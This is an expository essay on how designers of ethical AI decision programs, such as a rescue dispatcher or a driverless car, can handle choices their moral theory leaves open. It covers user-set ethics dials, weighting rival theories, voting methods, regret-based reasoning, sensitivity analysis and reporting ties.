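| A false alarm costs 0.02 or 0.05 lives | Facts |
| A follower of Rawls applies maximin to chances or to results | Neither |
| A follower of double effect compares harm and benefit by difference or by ratio | Neither |

Disagreement about a choice in the first group usually comes from a mistake, and it should end when somebody points out the mistake. Disagreement about facts is reasonable while the evidence is thin. Only the last group supports the stronger version of the thesis.

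Some choices belong to more than one group. Better data would weaken the case for the liver scheme's five-year limit, but even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether to adjust the extra years for quality.

People can also disagree about which group a choice belongs to. One utilitarian may think that "maximise total welfare" rules out discounting welfare just because it comes later, and another may think the phrase leaves this open. Similarly, a utilitarian who identifies welfare with expected utility will regard pure risk aversion as an error, but one who agrees with Buchak will not. In such cases, the builders are arguing about what their theory means, so the critic who said that their dispute was really about theory has a point.

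### How often the verdicts differ

Even a reasonable disagreement hardly matters if the rival programs nearly always do the same thing. Stenseke gives some reasons to expect this. Philosophers invent cases like the trolley problem to show where theories disagree, so their examples are a biased sample. We also tend to call a situation "moral" only when there is a conflict, and overlook the many occasions when everyone agrees. For example, we don't ask drivers to justify stopping at a red light, though they could appeal either to the consequences or to a duty.

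Stenseke also cites Derek Parfit's view that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism converge. Parfit compared their followers to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Stenseke acknowledges that this view is controversial.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and they concern different theories, not different versions of the same theory. They also depend on ordinary good sense, which machines lack unless somebody builds it in, so programs may agree less often than people do.

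Researchers could measure how often programs disagree by running them on the same past calls, but they would have to choose the calls carefully. Suppose a service takes 50,000 calls a year, and on 100 occasions two accidents need the same team. If two programs disagree on 15 of these occasions, they disagree on only 0.03% of calls. A test on 1,000 random calls would have a 74% chance of finding no disagreement, while a test on the 100 difficult ones would find all 15. The objection would be strong if programs also agreed on nearly all the difficult calls, across every setting that someone seriously defends.

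In the earlier example, counting lives and counting life-years led to different choices, and neither choice was close. So a critic would be wrong to object that a different setting changes the decision only when the options are almost equally good, and that little is therefore at stake. The objection is often true of settings that builders can adjust gradually, such as a discount rate. But even when two options are nearly equal in total, the choice between them decides who survives.

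### Picking among acceptable settings

If several settings are acceptable and no argument favours one of them, perhaps the builders can just pick one. According to this objection, someone who loses as a result may be unlucky, but nobody has wronged them.

We can test this on followers of Rawls whose program, as in an earlier example, sums people's chances of survival but counts each chance only up to a cutoff. One plan gives three people chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35.

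| Cutoff | First plan | Second plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9 | Second |
| 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.0 | First |

"Badly off" is vague, like "heap". If you take grains of sand away from a heap one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but nobody can say at which grain. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) describes three accounts of vagueness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Epistemicists think there is an exact boundary but we don't know where it is. Semantic indeterminists think a word's boundary depends on what its users agree on, so different communities can draw it in different places. Ontic incomparabilists think that even complete knowledge of the universe would give us no objective reason to prefer one boundary to another.

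If the epistemicists are right, a builder who chooses 0.3 and a colleague who chooses 0.5 can't both be correct, though neither can prove the other wrong. They are in much the same position as two people with thin records. On the other two accounts, both cutoffs could be acceptable, and the case for just picking one is stronger. But not every cutoff is acceptable, because someone with a 95% chance of survival isn't badly off on any account.

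Dobbe and colleagues connect each account with a way of designing AI systems. Epistemicists tend to favour learning people's preferences from their behaviour, as if there were a right answer to discover. Semantic indeterminists look for measures of fair outcomes that a community can accept, and incomparabilists stress people's right to refuse a system altogether. Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete and argue that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness. The table above supports this argument, since the arithmetic is correct for both cutoffs.

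Chang also says that other choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in value, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job in an orchestra and a job in a hospital. If the jobs were equally good, adding a £200 bonus to one would make it better, but the bonus probably wouldn't settle the matter for her. Chang would say that these jobs are on a par, and that in such cases "it may matter very much which you choose".

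Fair chances and fair results may be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, saving a little fuel would be reason enough for a builder who favours fair chances to switch to fair results, but few builders would switch. A program that gives every option a single score can't represent parity, because one score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another.

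According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang recommends that a machine facing a hard choice stop and wait for a person to decide. The paper replies that picking arbitrarily isn't always wrong. While a rescue dispatcher waits for a decision between two accidents, the people at both may die. Chang's advice suits the machine's builders better, since they can usually take a week to think.

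### From one person to millions

An earlier paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes Chang's argument that when our reasons are on a par, we can create a new reason by committing ourselves to one option. So the woman with two job offers doesn't have to toss a coin. She can decide to be a musician, which gives her a reason to take the orchestra job. A software company can't create such a reason for the people who call a rescue service, because they haven't committed themselves to anything and most of them have never heard of the company.

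Dobbe and colleagues recognise that Chang was writing about a single person or authority. They think a choice becomes political when it affects many people with different interests and unequal power. Someone making such a choice may no longer be able to pick an option without wronging anyone. As Thoma showed in discussing scale, a designer who settles thousands of cases at once may have reasons that a single driver lacks.

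A landlord with one flat and two equally good applicants may choose between them on a whim. But if a company with ten thousand flats settles every such tie in alphabetical order, people whose surnames begin with W will lose almost every time. They have a good complaint, even though each decision would have been acceptable by itself. Similarly, if 40 human coordinators break near-ties between accidents in different ways, the losses will be spread among different kinds of caller, but if a single program replaces the coordinators, the same kind of caller may always lose.

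A uniform rule also has advantages, because it treats callers in the same situation alike and lets outsiders check what the program does. A program that tossed a coin in each close case would spread the losses more evenly, but some people would find it outrageous to lose a relative to a coin toss. Builders may therefore keep some freedom to pick among acceptable settings, but they need to check who loses over thousands of decisions as well as whether each decision is acceptable. They also can't use that freedom as an excuse to choose the setting that saves their company money.

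### What people think of designers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people judge designers differently from those who act on the spot. In August 2025 they surveyed 1,002 American adults about a mine train with no brakes that is about to kill the four miners on board. Someone, or something, can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Each participant read one of four versions. The first had a repairman at the switch and the second an advanced robot. The other two added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and asked participants to judge either the robot or the engineers. The survey, published in April 2026, produced these results:

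| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The questions about the engineers were about programming the robot to divert the train. People judged the repairman and the robot about equally when the description left out the engineers. When it included them, fewer people approved of sacrificing the one miner. Familiarity with AI made no clear difference.

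The evidence for some of these gaps is weak. The 7.8-point difference between the repairman and the engineers on what they should do narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, as did both of the engineers' gaps on permissibility. The clearest result is the 13.4-point gap between the robot and the engineers on what they should do, which would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. People also judged the programmed robot much as they judged its engineers, so they may have been reacting more to the mention of programming than to who was responsible. In all four groups, a majority approved of diverting the train.

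Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. The first explanation fits the idea that designers have less freedom than individuals. In the participants' written reasons, which the researchers sorted with the help of a language model, duty-based reasoning was more common for the engineers (26.7%) than for the robot (17.3%). Objections to machines making such decisions were most common when people judged the programmed robot (12.4%). The two explanations may both be partly right.

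Builders can't settle their technical choices by following the majority in a survey like this. Chen and Xie accept that such data can't establish moral truths. They also found that 89 participants thought diverting the train was impermissible but should happen anyway, so a builder who wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which question to ask. The participants also didn't share a moral theory. Someone who rejects the sacrifice because they think killing is wrong disagrees with utilitarians about the theory, so their answer gives utilitarians no information about how to implement utilitarianism.

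Public opinion can still be useful evidence. If people would stop calling a rescue service because they distrusted its program, a utilitarian would need to count the lives lost as a result. But a survey about one runaway train can't show whether the program should count lives or life-years.

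## Ways of handling choices the theory leaves open

A rescue service has to keep answering calls, so it needs a program even while its builders disagree about whether to count lives or life-years. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a program without first settling that disagreement, but all of them introduce new technical choices.

### Letting the passenger decide

The builders could leave the choice to the user. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor 2017) describes an imagined driverless car with a dial that the user sets. In the egoistic position the car always protects its passengers, in the altruistic position it always protects people outside the car, and in the impartial position it counts everyone equally.

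Real emergencies involve probabilities, so they also describe a continuous dial. If the passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6, other people's lives get 0.4, and the car multiplies each weight by the chance of a death. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian:

Swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

Drive on: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The car drives on, although it would swerve if the weights were equal. At a setting of 0.95, it would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt this would be legal, and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be.

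Letting passengers set the dial has a legal advantage. Drivers who save themselves by harming someone else can often plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice may not have that defence because they are in no danger. A passenger who sets the dial might keep the defence, though they could still owe compensation and pay more for insurance.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory setting instead, because personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if none do. Suppose a town has a million residents, who all ride in cars and walk equally often. A hundred times a year, a car must kill either its one passenger or two pedestrians. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of death from these accidents, in chances per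 million.

| Resident's setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 100 | 300 |
| Selfish | 0 | 200 |

Choosing the selfish setting always lowers the resident's own risk by 100. But if everyone chooses it, each of them faces a risk of 200, when it could have been 100. The argument is weaker if people's habits differ, because someone who rides everywhere and never walks would be safer if every car were selfish.

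Contissa and colleagues cite surveys in which most people wanted others to use impartial cars but preferred to ride in cars that protected their own passengers, and disliked the idea of a law on the matter. A mandatory setting might therefore discourage people from using driverless cars. If the cars prevented 1,000 other deaths a year in this town, the mandatory setting would cause more deaths than it prevented once about 11% of residents refused to use them.

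Builders who share a theory have a more basic reason to be wary of the dial. A passenger who chooses 0.95 counts their own life 19 times as much as a pedestrian's, which violates "maximise total welfare". A utilitarian could justify offering the dial only as a way to get people into safer cars. The impartial position isn't fully specified either. In one of the paper's cases, driving on has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that adds up the risks drives on (0.9 expected deaths against 1.8), while one that follows Leben's version of maximin swerves. A rescue service has nobody suitable to set the dial, since the callers at Accident 1 and Accident 2 would turn it in opposite directions.

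*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. But a car without ethics settings still brakes or swerves in an emergency, so its engineers would be choosing who bears the risk without discussing it as an ethical question. A legislature can also fix some settings and leave others open. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, examines how far Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving does this. The act forbids cars to weigh one human life against another by personal characteristics, which presumably rules out counting life-years.

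### Spreading confidence over rival versions

Builders who can't decide between two versions of their theory could use both. They give each version a credence, or degree of confidence. For each option, the program multiplies each version's score by that version's credence and adds the results. Philosophers call the total the option's expected choiceworthiness. It accounts for doubt about morality the way expected value accounts for doubt about facts.

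Suppose the builders have 90% confidence in version 1, which scores option A at 1 and option B at 0. They have 10% confidence in version 2, which scores A at 0 and B at 100.

A: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

B: (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 100) = 10

The program picks B, even though the builders think the version recommending it is probably wrong. If they first rescale each version's scores to run from 0 to 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1, so the program picks A.

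Whether they should rescale depends on where the 100 comes from. If both versions measure welfare in the same unit, version 2 may give B a high score because it counts the suffering of fish on a flooded farm. Acting on a 10% chance that the fish suffer is then no stranger than buying fire insurance, and rescaling would remove the reason for doing so. But the 100 could instead come from a smaller unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get undue weight next to one measured in "utils".

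The dispatcher's builders would run into this problem if they had 90% confidence in counting lives and 10% in counting life-years. With the ages used earlier, the sums are:

Accident 1: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 60) = 6.9

Accident 2: (0.9 × 1.5) + (0.1 × 15) = 2.85

The team goes to Accident 1, but only because the program treats one life as equal to one year. If the builders decide that a life is worth more than 10 years, the team goes to Accident 2. They don't have to agree on an exact figure, which would be harder.

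A shared scale doesn't always help. In the earlier choice between tossing a coin to save one of two people (X) and a 45% chance of saving both (Y), maximin over chances scores X at 0.5 and Y at 0.45, while maximin over results scores them at 0 and 0.45. All four scores are probabilities of survival. But the gap between the options is 0.05 in the first version and 0.45 in the second, so a follower of Rawls who combines the two would need more than 90% confidence in the first before the program picked X. If the follower rescaled the scores to make the gaps equal, more than 50% would be enough.

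### When an unlikely theory takes over

Critics call it "fanaticism" when a theory with a low credence controls the decision because its scores are extreme. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one room of a burning building. In the room on the right, a collapsed person will die unless the robot helps. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home.

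| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 99% | −1 | −2 |
| Duty to save people in plain danger | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the theory with a credence of 1% recommends. Szabo and colleagues proved that, under the weighted sum, a theory can override all the others however low its credence, if its scores are far enough apart.

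Szabo and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to discard the most extreme scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the total credence, before adding up the rest. Discarding up to 10% at each end removes the duty from the robot's calculation, so it goes left. The other is to compare the options by their median scores, which prevents theories with less than half the credence from dominating the result. But then a theory with 51% of the credence always determines the choice, even if one with 49% predicts a catastrophe. They accept that this may be a serious drawback, and lean towards the first remedy, with a moderate share of the scores discarded.

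Somebody then has to choose how much to trim. In the case of A and B, trimming 10% removes version 2, so the program picks A, while trimming 5% keeps it, so the program picks B. The builders might do better to ask where the extreme numbers came from. In the robot's case, −10,000 is an unmeasured stand-in for the force of an obligation.

### Giving each theory a vote

Ecoffet and Lehman tried to avoid comparing scores across theories by using a voting system. In their method, Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and gets the same budget of votes to use during a run. Each theory's votes count in proportion to its credence.

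They tested this on simulated trolley problems and found two faults. When the machine faced a single trolley, each program spent its whole budget on the action its theory ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. Nash voting also rarely chose compromises. In one test, the machine could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Both the utilitarian and the duty-based theory ranked diverting the trolley second, but Nash voting almost never selected it, even when the two theories had nearly equal credence.

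Their other method, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. The machine calculates each theory's score for each action, then divides it by how much that theory's scores typically vary across the situations the machine meets. A theory therefore gains no influence by using bigger numbers, but an emergency with unusually high stakes still carries more weight. Variance voting did choose the compromise when the credences were close.

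However, an option that every theory rejects can change the result, as the trip nobody wanted did for the village minibus. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that harms a great many people. In a simplified calculation that measures the variation within this one choice, with ten people on the main track and one on the side track, the machine diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50% of the credence. With the button, the threshold rises to 77%, because doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and the difference between one death and ten is small by comparison.

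Deleting the button would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to do the same in more complicated ones. They don't recommend either method for all purposes. They cite Arrow's theorem about voting rules and expect that any method will have to give up something desirable, and that the best one will depend on the theories and the setting.

### Arguing from possible regret

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure, called hypothetical retrospection, that needs neither votes nor a common scale. You imagine each way your choice could turn out and ask whether, looking back, you could still defend it. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) retells one of Hansson's examples, in which you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you can still defend the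 choice, because you had a good chance of something far better. Taking the apple is harder to defend, because you gave up that chance.

Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program that looks for complaints against each outcome of an action. A complaint succeeds if some moral principle favours an outcome of another action and also favoured that action given what was known beforehand. For each principle, the program finds the probability that an action will end in an outcome open to complaint. It then adds these probabilities and picks the action with the lowest total.

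If the only principle is to maximise welfare, the program always picks the action with the highest expected welfare. No complaint against that action can succeed, because no other action looked better beforehand, whereas every action with lower expected welfare has at least one outcome open to complaint. If the rescue team goes to Accident 2 and saves nobody, the person left at Accident 1 cannot successfully complain. Builders who accept pure risk aversion will therefore think that the program's design wrongly decides the question of risk in advance.

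The procedure does more when builders combine several principles. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, apply it to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, and so a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies and 10% that both die.

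Taking the insulin leads to 0.5 expected deaths and waiting to 0.84. If the program compares only these two plans and its only principle is to save lives, waiting is open to complaint whenever Hal dies, which is 84% of the time. Taking the insulin is never open to complaint, so Hal should take it. If the builders add an equally ranked rule against stealing, the program recommends waiting, because taking the insulin breaks that rule in every outcome and its total rises to 100%. If they rank saving lives above the rule, the complaints about stealing no longer count and he should take it. They could also change the result by accident, because listing the rule twice in different words would double the complaints about stealing.

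The dispatcher's builders could use the procedure to combine lives and life-years without deciding how many years a life is worth. Going to Accident 1 is certain to be open to complaint under the principle of saving lives. Going to Accident 2 is certain to be open to complaint under the principle of saving life-years, because even a successful rescue there saves 30 years instead of 60. The totals are equal, so the program can't choose. If the person at Accident 1 had only 20 years left, a successful rescue at Accident 2 would no longer be open to complaint, so the total for Accident 2 would fall to 50% and the team would go there.

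### Running the program again with other settings

Builders who can't agree on a setting can run a sensitivity analysis, in which they rerun the system with different defensible settings and see which decisions change. Kolker and colleagues' first paper does this on a small scale. In its example, a university library's program has detected that all the other students preparing for a test borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book to a student who is revising the night before, which raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%. But this means using the other students' data without permission, and there is a 5% chance that they will find out.

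| What counts | Recommend the book? |
|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | Yes |
| Passing (+1) and others finding out (−1) | Yes |
| Passing (+1) and others finding out (−5) | No |
| Passing, and others finding out as an immeasurably greater harm | No |
| Passing, and a rule against misusing data | No |

The third result is very close. The recommendation adds 0.24 to the chance of passing, and the expected penalty for discovery is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so lowering the penalty from 5 to below 4.8 would reverse the result.

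The 2025 paper runs a longer version of Hal's case with seven settings. The delivery is 200 minutes away, somebody may catch Hal on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. When the program ranks the two lives equally or puts Hal's first, he takes the insulin. When it puts Carla's first, he waits. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raises the total for complaints from 0.11 to 0.24, but Hal still takes the insulin, since waiting that long would almost certainly kill him. With a rule that allows taking it for payment, he leaves as much money as he can. In the last two settings, the program considers Carla's interests but not Hal's and has to get him the insulin within a limited budget, so it chooses a plan that is less dangerous for her. Six of the seven settings put Carla at some risk, and whether Hal takes the insulin or waits depends mainly on how the program ranks the two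 lives.

Kolker and colleagues picked these settings by hand. Ecoffet and Lehman tested a wide range of credences and numbers of people on the track, and mapped where the decision changed. They made this practical by training their programs to accept any credence as an input, which avoided retraining for each run.

We can do the same for the dispatcher with three units, two success rates at Accident 2 and two attitudes to risk. "Cautious" here means squaring the probability of success, as in the earlier example of Buchak's formula. The table shows which accident the team goes to.

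| Unit | 50%, neutral | 50%, cautious | 30%, neutral | 30%, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life-years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Life-years, at most five per person | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the twelve runs favour Accident 1, but the builders shouldn't treat this as a vote. Someone could change the count by adding caps of six, seven and eight years, all of which give the same answers as the cap of five. The table is more useful for showing which arguments they can skip. Builders who have agreed to be cautious don't need to agree on a unit for this call, and those who count life-years in full don't need to settle the success rate.

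It also shows that changing one setting at a time can mislead the builders. If they started with life-years, a 30% success rate and caution, changing any one or two of these would not send the team to Accident 2, but changing all three would. Builders who changed only one at a time might conclude that none of these choices mattered.

Publishing the settings lets other people run such tests. Patients' groups could criticise the five-year limit in the liver scheme because they knew about it. But people can also exploit what they know. If callers learn that the dispatcher counts victims, some will exaggerate the number.

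### Reporting that the principles do not decide

A program can also report that it has no answer. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes that developers write selected moral principles as checkable rules and use them throughout an AI system's training as well as when it acts. Its demonstration program gives protecting life priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares two actions at the highest priority first and ranks the one that breaks fewer rules higher. If they are equal, it compares them at the next level down. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying doesn't, so the program ranks the lie higher but still records it as a breach of truthfulness.

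If two actions break the same number of rules at every level, the program reports that its principles do not determine which to choose. The developers can then ask a person, add a principle or use a non-ethical criterion such as cost. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". They also suggest reviewing these cases later to find gaps in the principles.

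The dispatcher's tie reports are an imperfect guide to reasonable disagreement because they flag some cases they shouldn't and miss others. Each rule is either broken or not, regardless of how many people are affected. If leaving anyone at an accident counts as endangering life, the dispatcher breaks the rule wherever it sends the team, so it would report a tie even if the team could save 300 people for certain at Accident 2. The program also reports nothing when its answer depends on a disputed priority. Someone who ranked privacy above avoiding serious harm would reverse some of its decisions, but the program would present those decisions as settled. Drechsler and Plump accept that formal rules can expose disagreement over priorities but can't resolve it, and they want developers to keep a record of each version so that others can inspect it.

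Builders could combine the report with a sensitivity analysis, so that the program flags any call on which defensible settings give different answers. They would have to decide which settings to include and how many must differ to trigger a flag. If the program flagged half its calls, the staff would soon learn to ignore the flags. The program would also need a default for calls that nobody has time to review.

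### Choosing how to choose

These methods leave open how to choose between them. Robinson thinks it is unclear whether moral disagreement calls for a theory, a compromise or a search for the truth, and imagines a machine that makes decisions for people who disagree. Some of them think a law requiring seat belts is a duty because it would save lives, and others think it is an outrage against freedom. The machine might look for a compromise, such as a small fine. But people could also disagree about whether to compromise or to treat everyone's views as evidence of the truth, and then about how to settle that disagreement.

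Robinson concludes that the machine has to start with a rule that its designers picked without complete agreement or certainty. Robinson calls such decisions "morally risky design choices" and advises making the ones that carry the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a choice is to be wrong and how much would be lost if it were. This advice doesn't favour any of the three approaches in general. A compromise based on opinions about health care that a machine guessed from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than weighing the considered views of moral philosophers, but with better information about people's opinions, the compromise could be less risky.

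The advice is sensible, but it doesn't end the regress. To compare moral risks, designers need some idea of how bad each mistake would be, so they again face the problem of putting different theories on one scale. Robinson also recognises that a person who is nearly sure of one theory won't think that building a machine to follow that theory is risky.

With several of the methods, this regress does not reopen every decision. If every version of the theory ranks the same option first, the weighted sum (with or without rescaling), the median and hypothetical retrospection all rank it first too. (Nash voting may not.) People who disagree about which of these methods to use can therefore get different decisions only where the versions already conflict. If two versions disagree on 15 of a service's 100 difficult calls, the choice of method can affect at most those 15. If the methods agree on nine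 of them, it affects only the other six.

The number may not fall. For A and B, the argument about rescaling leads to the same two options as the argument it replaced. The six remaining calls may also be the ones people care about most. But the builders can stop adding levels when a further choice would change none of the decisions they have tested, or when too little is at stake to justify more argument. For any calls that remain, somebody with the authority, such as the rescue service's board, has to pick a rule that the theory doesn't supply.
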